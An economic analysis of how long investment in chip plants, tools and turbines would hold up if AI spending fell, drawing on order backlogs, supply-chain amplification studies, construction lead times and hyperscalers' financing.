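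Advance payments for chipmaking tools seem to have been small before the current rush. A note to Applied Materials' accounts, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Contract Balances and Performance Obligations*, shows that about $2.4 billion of its fiscal 2025 revenue came from contract liabilities held at the start of the year, which are mainly amounts billed to customers for goods and services not yet delivered. That was about one month's sales, which suggests that many customers would have lost little money by cancelling.

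Reservations are looser still. A turbine customer first signs a slot reservation agreement, which holds a place in the production schedule, and turns it into an order later. GE Vernova gives the example of Oglethorpe Power, a group of electricity cooperatives in Georgia, which reserved a slot in late 2024, expected to place the order in 2025 and planned to start running the power plant in 2029. Reservations have grown faster than firm orders:

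| | Firm backlog | Slot reservations | Reservations as a share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 29 GW | 21 GW | 42% |
| September 2025 | 33 GW | 29 GW | 47% |
| December 2025 | 40 GW | 43 GW | 52% |
| June 2026 | 53 GW | 63 GW | 54% |

The March figures come from GE Vernova (2025), which described the reservations as "not yet in backlog". The September and December figures come from the company's January call with investors (GE Vernova, 2026), and the June figures come from Turbomachinery Magazine. The 116 GW backlog reported in headlines is the sum of the two columns.

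If GE Vernova's output rises steadily from 20 GW a year to 24 GW in 2028, the firm orders it held in June 2026 will run out in late 2028. The further increase to 30 GW in 2030 therefore depends on reservations and on orders that customers have not yet placed. GE Vernova warns investors that reservations "may not result in orders" and that it could end up "over-invested in our facilities".

A cancellation penalty doesn't keep a factory busy, even if the customer pays it in full. In 2024, for example, GE Vernova recorded revenue from settling a cancelled offshore wind project, but the settlement gave its workers no turbines to build.

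Suppliers may also choose not to enforce their contracts. During the chip shortage of 2021, the American chipmaker Microchip gave priority to customers who placed 12 months of orders they could not cancel or postpone. When the shortage ended, customers had more chips than they needed, and Microchip let many of them delay deliveries. Its quarterly sales fell by 58%, from $2.29 billion in mid-2023 to $0.97 billion in early 2025. Forcing customers to take the chips would have kept sales up for a while, but they would have stored the chips and ordered fewer later. Toolmakers also have reason not to enforce their contracts, because they depend on a handful of chipmakers and will want to sell them the next generation of machines.

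### Double ordering

Long lead times can inflate orders even if nobody behaves strategically. A group of chipmakers that needs 100 tools a month must have 600 on order if delivery takes six months, and 2,400 if it takes two years. If the lead time rises from six months to two years over one year, the chipmakers have to order an extra 1,800 tools, so their orders average 250 a month even though they still need only 100. If the lead time later returns to six months just as quickly, their net orders average −50 a month, which means they place no new orders and cancel 50 existing ones each month.

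Some of the rush for 2028 tools must come from chipmakers ordering earlier because lead times have more than doubled. The chipmakers intend to use every tool, but the early orders make their expansion look faster than it is.

Shortages also tempt customers to order more than they want. In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang analysed what happens when a supplier divides scarce goods in proportion to orders. A customer that needs 100 units and expects to receive half of its order will order 200. Customers may also double order, placing the same order with two suppliers, taking whichever delivery comes first and cancelling the other. Once supply improves, the surplus orders disappear, and the supplier discovers that part of its backlog was never real demand.

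권 attributes the early contracts to chipmakers' fear of falling behind competitors if they don't secure tools in advance. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang would expect inflated orders in that situation, but the fear alone doesn't prove that orders are inflated. The scope for double ordering also varies. A power company can reserve turbines from both GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, but a chipmaker can't order the most advanced lithography machines from two suppliers because only ASML makes them.

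Duplication can still arise further down the chain. If Samsung, SK hynix and Micron each plan a plant to win the same order from Nvidia, all three will order tools for plants they intend to build, but there will be customers for only one plant's output. ASML could not detect this by checking each order, because every order would be genuine.

### How small changes grow along the supply chain

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang also showed that orders can swing more than sales when firms do nothing but update their forecasts sensibly. Suppose a server maker sells 100 servers a month and keeps three months of processors in stock or on order. Sales fall to 90, and it expects them to stay there. It now needs 270 processors instead of 300, so that month it orders 90 − 30 = 60. A 10% fall in sales has become a 40% fall in orders. In general:

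fall in orders = (1 + months of stock and orders held) × fall in sales

The swing is larger when lead times are longer. With 12 months of processors in stock or on order, the same 10% fall in sales would reduce orders by 130, from 100 to −30, so the server maker would order nothing that month and cancel 30 processors it had already ordered. Orders would recover to 90 once the stock had adjusted, but at first the chipmaker can't tell whether the server maker is adjusting its stock or expects a slump.

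Long lead times create large backlogs, which protect production and delay a downturn. But long lead times also make customers' orders more sensitive to bad news, which works against that delay.

Orders for factory machines tend to swing the most. Edward Anderson, Charles Fine and Geoffrey Parker studied American machine tools in *Upstream Volatility in the Supply Chain* (2000), using data from 1961 to 1991. While American GDP typically changed by 2% or 3% a year, vehicle production rose or fell by up to about 20% and machine-tool orders by 60% or more. The accelerator effect explains much of the difference.

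In the paper's simulation, toolmakers could do little to steady their orders by changing how they forecast demand, although smoother planning helped them keep experienced workers and raised productivity. Their customers could make those orders much steadier by reacting less to each change in sales. If the same holds for AI, a few large chipmakers would have much of the influence over how sharply tool orders fall in a downturn.

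Swings in demand don't always grow as they move up a supply chain. Gérard Cachon, Taylor Randall and Glen Schmidt examined American industry data in 2007 and found such amplification among wholesalers but not generally among retailers or manufacturers. Many firms smoothed out seasonal swings. The study covered all kinds of goods, however, so its findings may not apply to chipmaking tools, which are more like machine tools than groceries.

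### Orders as an early sign of investment

Orders for machinery should predict investment if customers accept what they have ordered. In *Orders, Production, and Investment* (1973), Victor Zarnowitz examined decades of data and found that orders fluctuated more than deliveries, with backlogs absorbing much of the difference. Orders for plant and equipment typically turned about two quarters before the spending did. The lead was longer at peaks than at troughs, because firms had built up backlogs during the boom.

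Japan's Cabinet Office publishes a monthly survey of machinery orders, and analysts commonly treat its main series as a guide to business investment six to nine months ahead. The series covers orders from private Japanese firms but excludes ships and orders from electric power companies, which are large and erratic, so it misses much of the equipment with the longest lead times. It also excludes orders from foreign customers, so a Korean chipmaker's order to Tokyo Electron is counted separately. A fall in foreign orders for Japanese chipmaking tools would be an early sign of lower facility investment in Korea and Taiwan.

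These leads cover only the last part of the delay, from a chipmaker's order to its recorded investment. If chipmakers cut their tool orders as soon as hyperscalers spent less, and lead times were normal, investment would fall about half a year later. Today's longer lead times could extend that delay to a year or more if cancellations stay low.

Official statistics rarely show cancellations separately. The US Census Bureau calculates new orders for most goods by rearranging the backlog identity:

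new orders, net of cancellations = deliveries + change in backlog

In net order figures, a month with 100 new orders and 40 cancellations looks the same as one with 60 new orders and none, though the difference matters for judging whether a backlog is firm. The steady rise in core capital goods orders from August to October shows only that new orders outweighed cancellations among American manufacturers as a whole.

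### Disclosures that would show whether orders are firm

Suppliers could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing a few more numbers:

- Cancellations and postponements, separately from new orders. An increase in postponements would probably be the earliest warning, because customers can ask for a later date without giving up their deposit.
- Deposits as a percentage of the order's value, whether they are refundable, and how cancellation fees rise as delivery approaches.
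- The backlog by year of delivery. A toolmaker with firm orders for 2028 is in a much stronger position than one with the same total due in the next six months.
- How many reservations become orders and how many lapse. GE Vernova reported that customers converted 10 GW of reservations in the second quarter of 2026, but a conversion rate also requires the number that expired.
- For data-centre equipment, how much of the backlog is for sites that already have permits and a power connection.

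Analysts could adjust turbine reservations the way Japan's Cabinet Office adjusts the forecasts in its machinery survey. Manufacturers report the orders they expect in the next quarter, and the Cabinet Office multiplies the total by the proportion of earlier forecasts that came true. If 80% of past turbine reservations had become orders, for example, an analyst could count GE Vernova's 63 GW of reservations as about 50 GW of orders.

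ASML stopped publishing its quarterly orders this year, saying they were too uneven to be a good guide to its business. Investors will have to rely more on its annual backlog figure, which might not show a wave of cancellations for months.

Applied Materials' next annual filing, due in December, should help check the reports of early contracts. A year ago, the company expected 31% of its backlog to take more than 12 months to fill. If chipmakers have placed purchase orders for 2028, that share should now be much higher. If it is still around 31%, many of the 2028 contracts are probably reservations that chipmakers can give up.

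## How long new factories take to build, and whether they can be stopped

Chipmakers usually start building a plant well before its tools arrive. The construction then adds to investment every month, even if demand has weakened. The U.S. Census Bureau measures construction spending by the value of work done each month, regardless of when a project started or when the owner paid the contractors. It collects this figure from owners for each project from start to completion. A plant that a firm approves at the height of a boom can therefore add to the investment figures for another two years.

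### How investment falls after approvals drop

Suppose the firms in an industry approve plants worth $800 million every quarter and pay for each quarter's plants evenly over eight quarters. At any time they have eight batches of plants under way, each costing $100 million a quarter, so they invest $800 million a quarter. Approvals then halve to $400 million. Every quarter, the firms finish one of the old batches and start a new one half its size, so investment falls by $50 million:

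investment after *n* quarters = 800 − 50*n*, for *n* up to 8

Investment starts to fall almost immediately, so the turning-point lag is close to zero. It is 25% lower after four quarters and 50% lower after eight, so the response lag, measured as the time to reach half the effect, is a year. The Chinese broker's estimate of about a year would fit this industry well if it refers to the response lag.

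The example is more realistic if it includes the time firms need to plan, between the decision to build and the start of construction, as well as the time they need to build. It should also allow for uneven spending, because firms pay for the building before the tools. The last two rows of the table assume that firms spend 25% of the money on the building in the first four quarters, and the rest on tools in the quarters after that.

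| Quarters after approvals halve | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even spending | 800 | 750 | 700 | 600 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Even spending after two quarters of planning | 800 | 800 | 800 | 700 | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| Building first, then tools | 800 | 775 | 750 | 700 | 550 | 400 | 400 |
| Building first, half the tools for existing projects postponed | 800 | 475 | 450 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

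(Investment in millions of dollars a quarter. The last row leaves out the postponed tools' eventual arrival, which would raise investment later.)

If firms equip every plant on schedule, investment is only 12.5% lower after a year, because spending on tools, the expensive part of the boom's projects, is still to come. If they postpone half the tools, investment falls by 41% in the first quarter. Firms approve the same plants and finish the same buildings in both cases, so nearly all of the delay before investment falls depends on whether they postpone tools.

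Spending on actual construction projects is also uneven. Montgomery (2006), in *Austrian persistence*, used American government surveys of more than 44,000 nonresidential projects built between 1961 and 1991. Spending on the average project peaked early and then declined steadily over roughly three years. Large factories and office buildings progressed more slowly and peaked later than small shops, so the even spending in the example fits them better than it fits small shops.

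Montgomery also compared these building times with statistical estimates of how long investment takes to respond to changes in factors such as interest rates. Investment responded much more slowly than construction times alone could explain. Spending on equipment was still responding after two and a half years, even though manufacturers can make most equipment quickly. Planning time explained only part of the difference. Montgomery attributes the remaining delay to the fact that some capital goods are useful only alongside others, so spending on one has to wait for another. A chipmaker, for example, can't install tools until the clean room is ready.

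### Measured times to plan and build

Mayer's *Plant and Equipment Lead Times* (1960) reported a 1954 survey of firms that had built or extended industrial plants. On average, seven months passed between the first drawings and the start of construction, and another 15 before completion. The survey overrepresented large plants, so the typical factory probably took less time.

For *The Facts About Time-To-Build* (2000), Koeva Brooks collected dates from newspapers and trade journals for plants built by American listed companies. New plants took around two years to build in most industries, regardless of their size or the state of the economy. Only 9% of the firms delayed or abandoned their projects.

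The largest of these studies, *Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2025), followed 386,648 American commercial building projects from 2003 to 2024. It used a construction-data company's monthly records of whether each project was in planning, under construction, finished or abandoned. The projects were apartment blocks, hotels, offices, shops and warehouses, and included no factories.

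| Study | Projects | Time to plan | Time to build | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mayer | US industrial plants, surveyed in 1954 | 7 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| Koeva Brooks | New plants of US listed companies | – | – | about 2 years |
| Millar and colleagues | US commercial buildings, 1999–2010 | 17 months (28 weighted by cost) | – | – |
| Glancy and colleagues | US commercial buildings, 2003–2024, weighted by value | 19 months | 18 months | 36 months |
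| Fernandes and Rigato | Large public and private projects in India | – | – | 2.5 years (median) |

The third row comes from *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel, 2012), which also describes Mayer's results and a 1968 study by Krainer. Krainer found that industrial projects generally took two to three years from board approval to completion. That may be the most useful interval for this question, because a board can react to news about AI on the day it votes.

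The studies disagree much more about how many projects firms drop. Glancy and colleagues found that developers abandoned 46% of projects (roughly 40% in an earlier version from 2024), while Koeva Brooks found that only 9% were either delayed or cancelled. The studies probably start counting at different points. The construction records include projects whose developer has just hired an architect or hasn't yet hired one, whereas a company usually tells a newspaper about a plant once it is fairly sure of building it.

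Developers abandoned almost all of these projects during planning. Once construction had started, they completed more than 99%. This supports both sides of the argument about AI, because firms nearly always finish buildings they have started but can easily drop those they have only planned.

Glancy and colleagues use a simple model to show how quickly the second effect can work:

construction starts = *λ* × *P* × *F*(*q*)

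*P* is the number of projects in planning, and *λ* (lambda) is the share of them that become ready to build each month. *F*(*q*) is the share of those ready projects that would cost less to build than *q*, the value of the finished building. If planning takes 19 months on average, *λ* is 1/19, so developers with 190 projects in planning have ten ready each month. If they go ahead with 54% of them, they start 5.4 a month. If bad news lowers *q* and they go ahead with only 40%, they start four a month. Construction starts therefore fall by 26% immediately, before developers plan fewer buildings.

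Similarly, during the financial crisis developers began less than half as many new plans as before, and in 2009 and 2010 they abandoned or deferred more projects than they started building. So the two extra quarters in the table's planning row apply only to firms that carry on with their plans. The need to plan delays an expansion more reliably than a cutback. Millar and colleagues found that in the three American recoveries before 2009, commercial construction reached its low about three quarters after the recession ended. They attribute this lag to the time developers need to plan.

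*Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Kydland and Prescott, 1982) put construction time into a model of the whole economy. In the model, a project takes four quarters, with 25% of its cost spent in each, so this quarter's investment partly reflects what firms decided up to three quarters ago. With that assumption, the fairly simple model reproduced many features of postwar American business cycles. But firms in the model can't abandon a project or change its pace, as real firms might in a slump.

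Firms sometimes change the pace of construction once a project is under way. Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, studied Indian firms after 2015, when regulators made banks set aside more money for bad loans and some banks had to lend less. Firms that relied more on those banks started fewer projects but completed existing ones faster. For a typical difference in exposure to the banks, project starts were 7.5% lower and the chance of completing a project in a given period was 6% higher. Firms sped up projects close to completion, which would soon bring in cash, and slowed those they had just begun.

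The Indian result doesn't necessarily contradict Koeva Brooks, who found that business cycles had no effect on building times. If firms speed up old projects and slow down new ones, the average building time may hardly change. For AI suppliers, the Indian result suggests that a slowdown could briefly raise spending on nearly finished plants, then lead to a steeper drop in spending once firms have completed them.

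### From an empty site to full output

Chip plants have taken about as long to build as other large factories, at least in Asia. John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined about 635 plants built between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or just over 22 months, to go from the start of construction to production. The average was 620 days in Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the United States.

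Unlike an office block, a chip plant costs more to equip than to build. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, expects chipmakers worldwide to spend $47.5 billion on building plants this year and $149 billion on tools (박, 2026, *AI 대호황에 반도체 장비투자 쑥…올해 1490억달러*). Buildings are therefore about 24% of the total. About a quarter is also a reasonable guess for a single new plant, though the share could be higher, because some of the tools go into existing plants, or lower, because today's buildings will need tools in 2028, when SEMI expects tool spending to be 30% higher.

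The table divides that quarter among the early stages and the rest among the later ones. The shares and times for each stage are rough estimates for a large plant, and in practice the stages overlap.

| Stage | Time | Share of cost | What the owner can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site: design, permits, groundworks | 6–12 months, often longer in the US | 1–3% | Drop the plan and keep or sell the land |
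| Shell: foundations, frame, roof | 9–12 months | 5–10% | Make the building weatherproof and stop |
| Clean room: filtered air, power, pure water, gases | 6–9 months | 12–18% | Fit out one part and leave the rest empty |
| First tools | 3–6 months | 15–25% | Postpone delivery, or send the tools to another plant |
| First wafers: trial production | 1–3 months | very little | Delay the start of sales |
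| Full output: the remaining tools | 12–24 months | 50–60% | Stop adding tools at any point |

The owner has two good points at which to stop the project. The first is before construction starts, when it has spent very little. The second is after the shell is up, when it has spent roughly a tenth of the total and the building can stand empty for years at modest cost. Stopping is less attractive once the clean room is running, because its air systems constantly use a lot of electricity, even when the plant makes nothing.

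Companies sometimes plan on having that second choice. Jonna Bournias of the engineering firm Page told an industry conference that chip designs change so fast that companies start building plants before they know exactly what they will make there (Bisnow, *Chip Manufacturers Are 'Getting Lapped' By Data Centers*). Building such a shell commits a company to having space available, but not to buying tools.

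Majd and Pindyck's *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* analyses projects of this kind, where the owner spends in stages, can't go faster than a certain pace and earns nothing until the project is finished. Because the owner can change the spending as news arrives, a calculation that treats the spending schedule as fixed misvalues the project. Forecasts that rely on Jorgenson's fixed weights have the same weakness.

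### Twenty new plants this year

SEMI follows 424 plants and production lines that use 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size for advanced chips. Its October outlook gives a good picture of what the industry plans to build:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plants and lines starting construction | – | 20 | 18 | – | – |
| Plants and lines opening or making first wafers | – | 13 | 23 | – | – |
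| Construction spending, $ billion | 39 | 47.5 | 63.3 | 68.4 | – |
| Tool spending, $ billion | 113 | 149 | 173 | 194 | 227 |
| Tool spending as forecast a year earlier, $ billion | 107 | 116 | 120 | 138 | – |

박 reports the construction spending and the plant counts, which exclude plants used only for research. The tool spending for 2025 comes from 许's *美洲晶圆厂设备支出2029年翻倍至406亿美元，AI资本开支竞赛转入订单验证期*, and the figures for 2027 and 2028 follow from the growth rates in SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026). The last row is from Evertiq's *Global 300mm fab equipment spending to reach $374B by 2028* (2025).

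Construction starts fall by a tenth in 2027, but construction spending rises by a third. This is the pattern in the worked example. Spending continues in 2027 on the larger number of plants started in 2026, though differences in plant size could also contribute. Tool spending keeps growing until 2029 and then falls by 6% in 2030.

The three years between this year's construction starts and the forecast peak in tool spending are strong evidence for a long delay only if chipmakers carry out their plans. SEMI bases its forecast mainly on those plans, which chipmakers made during a boom, so it can't show whether they would keep investing if AI spending fell.

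Plans for chip factories and their equipment also change quickly. In October 2025, SEMI expected chipmakers to spend $116 billion on tools in 2026, and a year later it expected $149 billion, 28% more. It raised its forecast for 2029 from $172 billion in April to $227 billion in October. Between its June and September quarterly reports, it updated its entries for 163 plants and lines, more than a third of those it tracks. A few of these changes may reflect better information or higher prices, but chipmakers must have added a lot of tools to their 2026 budgets within the year.

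If chipmakers could add that many tools in a year, they could probably remove as many. Removing them is easier in one respect, because toolmakers need spare capacity to deliver early but not to deliver late. However, chipmakers have since queued for tools up to two years ahead and may have paid larger deposits to do so.

If plants that start construction in mid-2026 take 20 to 24 months, as past averages for Korea, Taiwan and the United States suggest, they will produce their first wafers between about March and July 2028. Their owners would install the first tools in early 2028 and the rest over the following year or two. If AI investment falls in 2028, as Vicky Redwood expects, it would fall while the owners of these plants still had most of the money left to spend and could easily wait.

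### Plants that are running late

Companies often delay American chip plants, but for different reasons. Levin (2025) reports in *U.S. Semiconductor Plant Construction Advances, Other Work Slows Down* that Micron moved the opening of its first plant in New York state from 2028 to 2030, with later phases stretching to 2041. Micron said it had updated its dates after seeing how long other new American plants had taken. It was still going ahead with an expansion in Idaho, where it expected the first wafers in the second half of 2027, so the New York delay doesn't look like a response to weak demand.

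Intel's Ohio project shows that a company can slow a factory already under construction. The company first planned to open there in 2025, and production may now begin in the 2030s. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in July 2025 that Intel would slow construction to match demand, and called its investments of the previous few years "unwise and excessive". Intel also cut its planned capital spending for 2025 from about $23 billion to about $18 billion. Its finance chief, Dave Zinsner, said existing purchase commitments made it hard to cut further that year and that more reductions would follow in 2026.

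Intel gives a rough idea of how much commitments protect investment, though it is only one company and its troubles had little to do with AI spending. It badly wanted to spend less, but it cut its budget by 22% within the year and had to leave the rest of the cuts until the next year. That is faster than evenly spread spending would allow, but much slower than if half the tools could be postponed.

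Shortages explain many of the other delays. Companies at the conference that Bisnow covered described waits of up to two years for generators and electrical switchgear, and up to ten years for grid connections. They also said data centres were winning the competition for contractors. Justin Jurek of Hitec Power Protection, which supplies both industries, said some chip projects couldn't find contractors because a faster-moving data centre project nearby had hired them all.

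If so, a slowdown in data-centre construction would free up electricians, generators and grid capacity for the chip plants that have been waiting for them. Spending on those plants could then rise for a few quarters, even though a simple view of the supply chain implies that it should fall. This delay would be peculiar to the United States. Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have generally built faster and faced less competition from data centres, so the long American timetables are a poor guide to how long their investment would hold up.

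### Finishing the building and filling it

A plant that is no longer worth starting can still be worth finishing, because earlier spending reduces the cost that remains. Suppose a plant costs $20 billion, and demand then weakens so that it will be worth only $17 billion when complete. A firm that hasn't started should drop it. A firm that has already spent $5 billion on the building needs only $15 billion more, so finishing leaves it $2 billion better off than stopping, even though it loses $3 billion on the whole project.

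The same calculation explains why firms leave buildings empty. If the finished plant will be worth only $12 billion, the owner loses another $3 billion by equipping it, and should wait or give up. The building is about a quarter of the cost of a chip plant but most of the cost of an office block, where little may be left to pay by the time a slump arrives. The 99% completion rate for commercial construction is therefore good evidence that chipmakers would finish their buildings, but very weak evidence that they would equip them.

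A chipmaker can also install only some of the tools, because a half-equipped chip plant can make chips, unlike a half-finished office, which has no tenants. The owner can judge each group of tools by the extra chips it would produce. The money spent on earlier groups matters to that decision only where one missing tool holds up the whole line. The owner therefore has more places to stop than in the simple comparison of $15 billion with $17 billion.

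Intel announced Fab 42 in Arizona in 2011 and put up the building, but in 2014 decided to leave it without tools because it had enough capacity elsewhere. In 2017, it committed about $7 billion to equipping the plant, which began production in 2020. Samsung planned to open a plant in Taylor, Texas, in 2024, then held back on equipment while it looked for customers. It went ahead after Tesla placed an order worth $16.5 billion in July 2025. Both delays held up work for toolmakers, but construction workers finished most of theirs roughly when they would have anyway.

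Two examples are too few to show how common this is, and companies now have reasons not to leave shells empty. Memory makers are short of clean-room space and would probably fill new shells at the first sign of firm orders. Some plants also receive government subsidies that depend on reaching production. In a mild slowdown, where suppliers still expect to need the capacity a year or two later, most would probably install tools on time. In a deeper one, they seem likely to cut spending on tools first while construction continues.

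Korea reports facility investment and construction separately, so a split of that kind should show up in the figures. Both would hold up for a year or more if chipmakers were finishing their plants as planned. If they were leaving the buildings empty, facility investment in chipmaking equipment would drop within a few quarters while construction continued.

### What tool-installation records would show

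The best evidence would be a record, for each plant, of when the owner expected the tools to arrive and when they actually arrived. SEMI's database covers part of this, since it tracks plants from announcement through construction and equipment installation to volume production. But each edition contains only the latest schedule, so a researcher would also need old editions to compare what chipmakers planned before a downturn with what they did during it.

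For each plant, the record would have to include:

- the dates when the shell and the clean room were ready
- the planned date for the first tools, as it stood a year before, and the actual date
- the value of tools due in each of the next eight quarters, and how much of it arrived on time
- whether the owner cancelled the missing tools, postponed them or sent them to another plant

The third item matters most. If chipmakers in past downturns took delivery of 90% of the tools they had scheduled for the following year, investment would be largely fixed for a year, and the Chinese broker's estimate would be about right or even too short, given today's longer lead times. If they took only 60%, most of the protection against a slowdown would be gone within a couple of quarters, however many buildings were under construction. Tools sent to another plant also need to be counted separately for a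 single country, because a machine that Samsung moves from a Korean plant to Texas lowers Korea's investment but leaves the world total unchanged.

Until someone assembles such a record, monthly customs data are a workable substitute in Korea and Taiwan, which import many of their chipmaking tools. If those imports fell while new clean rooms were still opening, that would be strong evidence that chipmakers had begun leaving space empty. 2027 is an unusually good year to check because SEMI expects 23 openings.

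## How financing conditions lengthen or shorten the delay

A chipmaker can finish a half-built plant only if it can pay for it. In 2026, the hyperscalers, which place the orders, are spending nearly all the cash their businesses bring in and borrowing heavily as well, while the big chipmakers, which build the factories, are earning record profits. A credit squeeze would therefore probably reduce orders well before the big chipmakers ran short of money.

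### What the hyperscalers can pay for

The Hyundai Research Institute puts capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 95.5% of their operating cash flow, the cash their ordinary business generates. 财闻 reports this as the third-quarter figure, but it may cover four quarters. 김 cites KIEP totals for the latest four quarters of $691 billion in spending and $723.8 billion in cash flow, which give the same ratio.

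The ratio has been higher this year. The five companies have invested $557 billion since January, more than their operations brought in, according to *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (פדובה, 2026). Nam reports that Alphabet's capital spending was 121.4% of its operating cash flow. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter, partly because of a European Union fine and inventory purchases. Meta's was −$2.1 billion.

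KIEP's figures also show how much more of their revenue the companies now invest:

| | Capital spending as a share of revenue, Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Share price on the next trading day after Q3 2026 results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 36.7% | 52.5% | −7.0% |
| Microsoft | 25.0% | 42.7% | −0.2% |
| Alphabet | 23.4% | 40.3% | −12.6% |
| Amazon | 19.5% | 38.3% | – |

Microsoft's cash flow beat expectations, which may be why investors tolerated an equally large increase in its spending.

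A company's budget has to satisfy an identity:

capital spending = operating cash flow + new borrowing and share sales + cash from reserves − dividends, buybacks and debt repayments

Suppose the five companies want to increase capital spending by 40% from KIEP's total, to $967 billion, and their cash flow grows by 20%, to $869 billion. They would need another $99 billion, plus enough to cover their payouts to shareholders and lenders. If they couldn't borrow and stopped those payouts, they could still increase spending by 26%. Losing access to the bond market would slow the growth of AI spending but wouldn't by itself reduce it below its current level.

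Suppliers' investment in new capacity would still be 36% lower under the simple accelerator, because yearly spending would rise by $178 billion instead of $276 billion. If the hyperscalers' cash flow also stopped growing, they could increase their spending by only 5%.

The combined figures make the group look safer than some of its members are, since Oracle can't use Microsoft's cash to pay its bills. They also leave out AI developers and smaller cloud companies, many of which rely on outside money for most of their spending.

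### Bonds, leases and purchase commitments

The five companies issued $182 billion of bonds from January to October, twice as much as in all of 2025, by Hyundai's count. They have had little trouble finding buyers. According to IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, Meta received $125 billion of orders for a $30 billion bond sale in October 2025 and paid 0.98 percentage points more interest on its 30-year bonds than the American government.

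Lenders were just as keen to finance a supplier this June. *AI 부채 붐 = AI 인프라 투자 붐* (박상현, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds and attracted about $85 billion of demand. This demand let Nvidia cut the premium on its ten-year bonds from the 0.75 percentage points it first proposed to 0.5.

In July, the cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt against default with credit default swaps (CDS) rose quickly, most of all for Oracle. 박상현's *하이퍼스케일러발 신용 리스크 일부 가시화* (2026) attributed this to weaker free cash flow, an unexpectedly large supply of long-term bonds, higher government bond yields and the conflict with Iran, but considered it too early for serious concern.

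Companies have since arranged other kinds of funding. In about a week around the end of October, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle disclosed plans to raise more than $131 billion through borrowing and share sales, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). The largest item, an $80 billion credit line for Amazon, would cover more than four months of its capital spending at this year's rate, even if investors stopped buying its bonds.

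Bond figures understate what the companies owe, because accounting rules keep a lease off the balance sheet until it begins. In its filing for the quarter to November 2025, Oracle disclosed $248 billion of such leases, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts leases that have not yet begun at 113% of five companies' adjusted debt. Purchase commitments, including Alphabet's $924 billion, are additional.

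Some leases are shorter but include a guarantee. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana belongs to a $27 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta can leave after four years, but it may have to compensate the investors, by up to about $28 billion, if the campus has lost value by then. Leaving is therefore more expensive in a slump than when data centres are scarce.

Commitments like these sustain spending on equipment and sites that companies have already ordered, but they can make new orders fall more sharply. Suppose a hyperscaler has already committed $70 billion of a $100 billion budget. If tighter credit lowers the budget to $85 billion, total spending falls by 15%, but the money for new orders falls by half, from $30 billion to $15 billion. A supplier considering another factory would see that larger drop in its order book.

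### Why suppliers could keep building

The length of time a supplier can keep building in a slump depends on how much money it has and how quickly it is using it up:

quarters of funding = (cash + unused credit + new deposits − debt falling due) / (quarterly investment − quarterly operating cash flow)

A supplier might spend $3 billion a quarter on plants it has already started. If falling chip prices cut its operating cash flow from $4 billion a quarter to $1 billion, it needs $2 billion a quarter from elsewhere. With $6 billion in cash and a $2 billion credit line, it can cover that shortfall for four quarters.

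| | Money available | Lasts for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash and credit line | $8 billion | 4 quarters |
| Customers also pay $2 billion in deposits | $10 billion | 5 quarters |
| No deposits, and a $4 billion bond falls due | $4 billion | 2 quarters |
| The bond falls due and the bank withdraws the credit line | $2 billion | 1 quarter |

Retained profits are the most dependable of these sources. SK hynix ended 2025 with about 34.9 trillion won of cash and 22.2 trillion won of debt, and 2026 has been very profitable so far. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and others, spent just over half of its operating cash flow on capital projects in 2025. Both companies can finish the plants they have started without selling bonds.

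Customer deposits also help finance suppliers. Micron, the American memory maker, collects them under its long-term supply agreements. A deposit is in effect a loan from the customer, usually interest-free, when a bank might have refused to lend. But the supplier normally subtracts the deposit from a later bill, so it receives less cash when it delivers the chips.

During the financial crisis, new bank loans to large American borrowers fell by 47% between the third and fourth quarters of 2008, according to Victoria Ivashina and David Scharfstein. Firms with existing credit lines could still draw on them, and many did so as a precaution.

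Governments can also keep funding factories when private lenders would not. Korea has set up a 150 trillion won fund for strategic industries, including chips, and China's third national chip fund, created in 2024, has 344 billion yuan. Some support has a deadline, which may change the timing of investment more than the total. A 2025 American law raised the tax credit for chip plants from 25% to 35%, but only for plants started by the end of 2026. Unless Congress extends the credit, American construction starts could drop in 2027 for reasons unrelated to AI.

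Strong finances mainly help suppliers complete plants they still consider worth finishing. Even a memory maker that has saved two years of profits might leave a new plant without tools during a glut.

They may also protect less than they seem to, because companies often spread profits from one business across others. Owen Lamont's 1997 study of American oil companies showed that when the oil price collapsed in 1986, they cut investment in their non-oil businesses that year, although demand there had not changed. If its memory profits fell, Samsung could likewise delay plants that make other companies' chips.

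### What could cut off the money

Companies are most vulnerable in a credit squeeze when they have to repay debt. Heitor Almeida, Murillo Campello and colleagues compared similar American firms, some of which happened to have a large part of their long-term debt falling due just after the 2007 credit crisis began, while the others' debt fell due later. The firms that had to repay sooner cut their quarterly investment by 2.5 percentage points of capital more than the others did, or about a third of what they had been investing.

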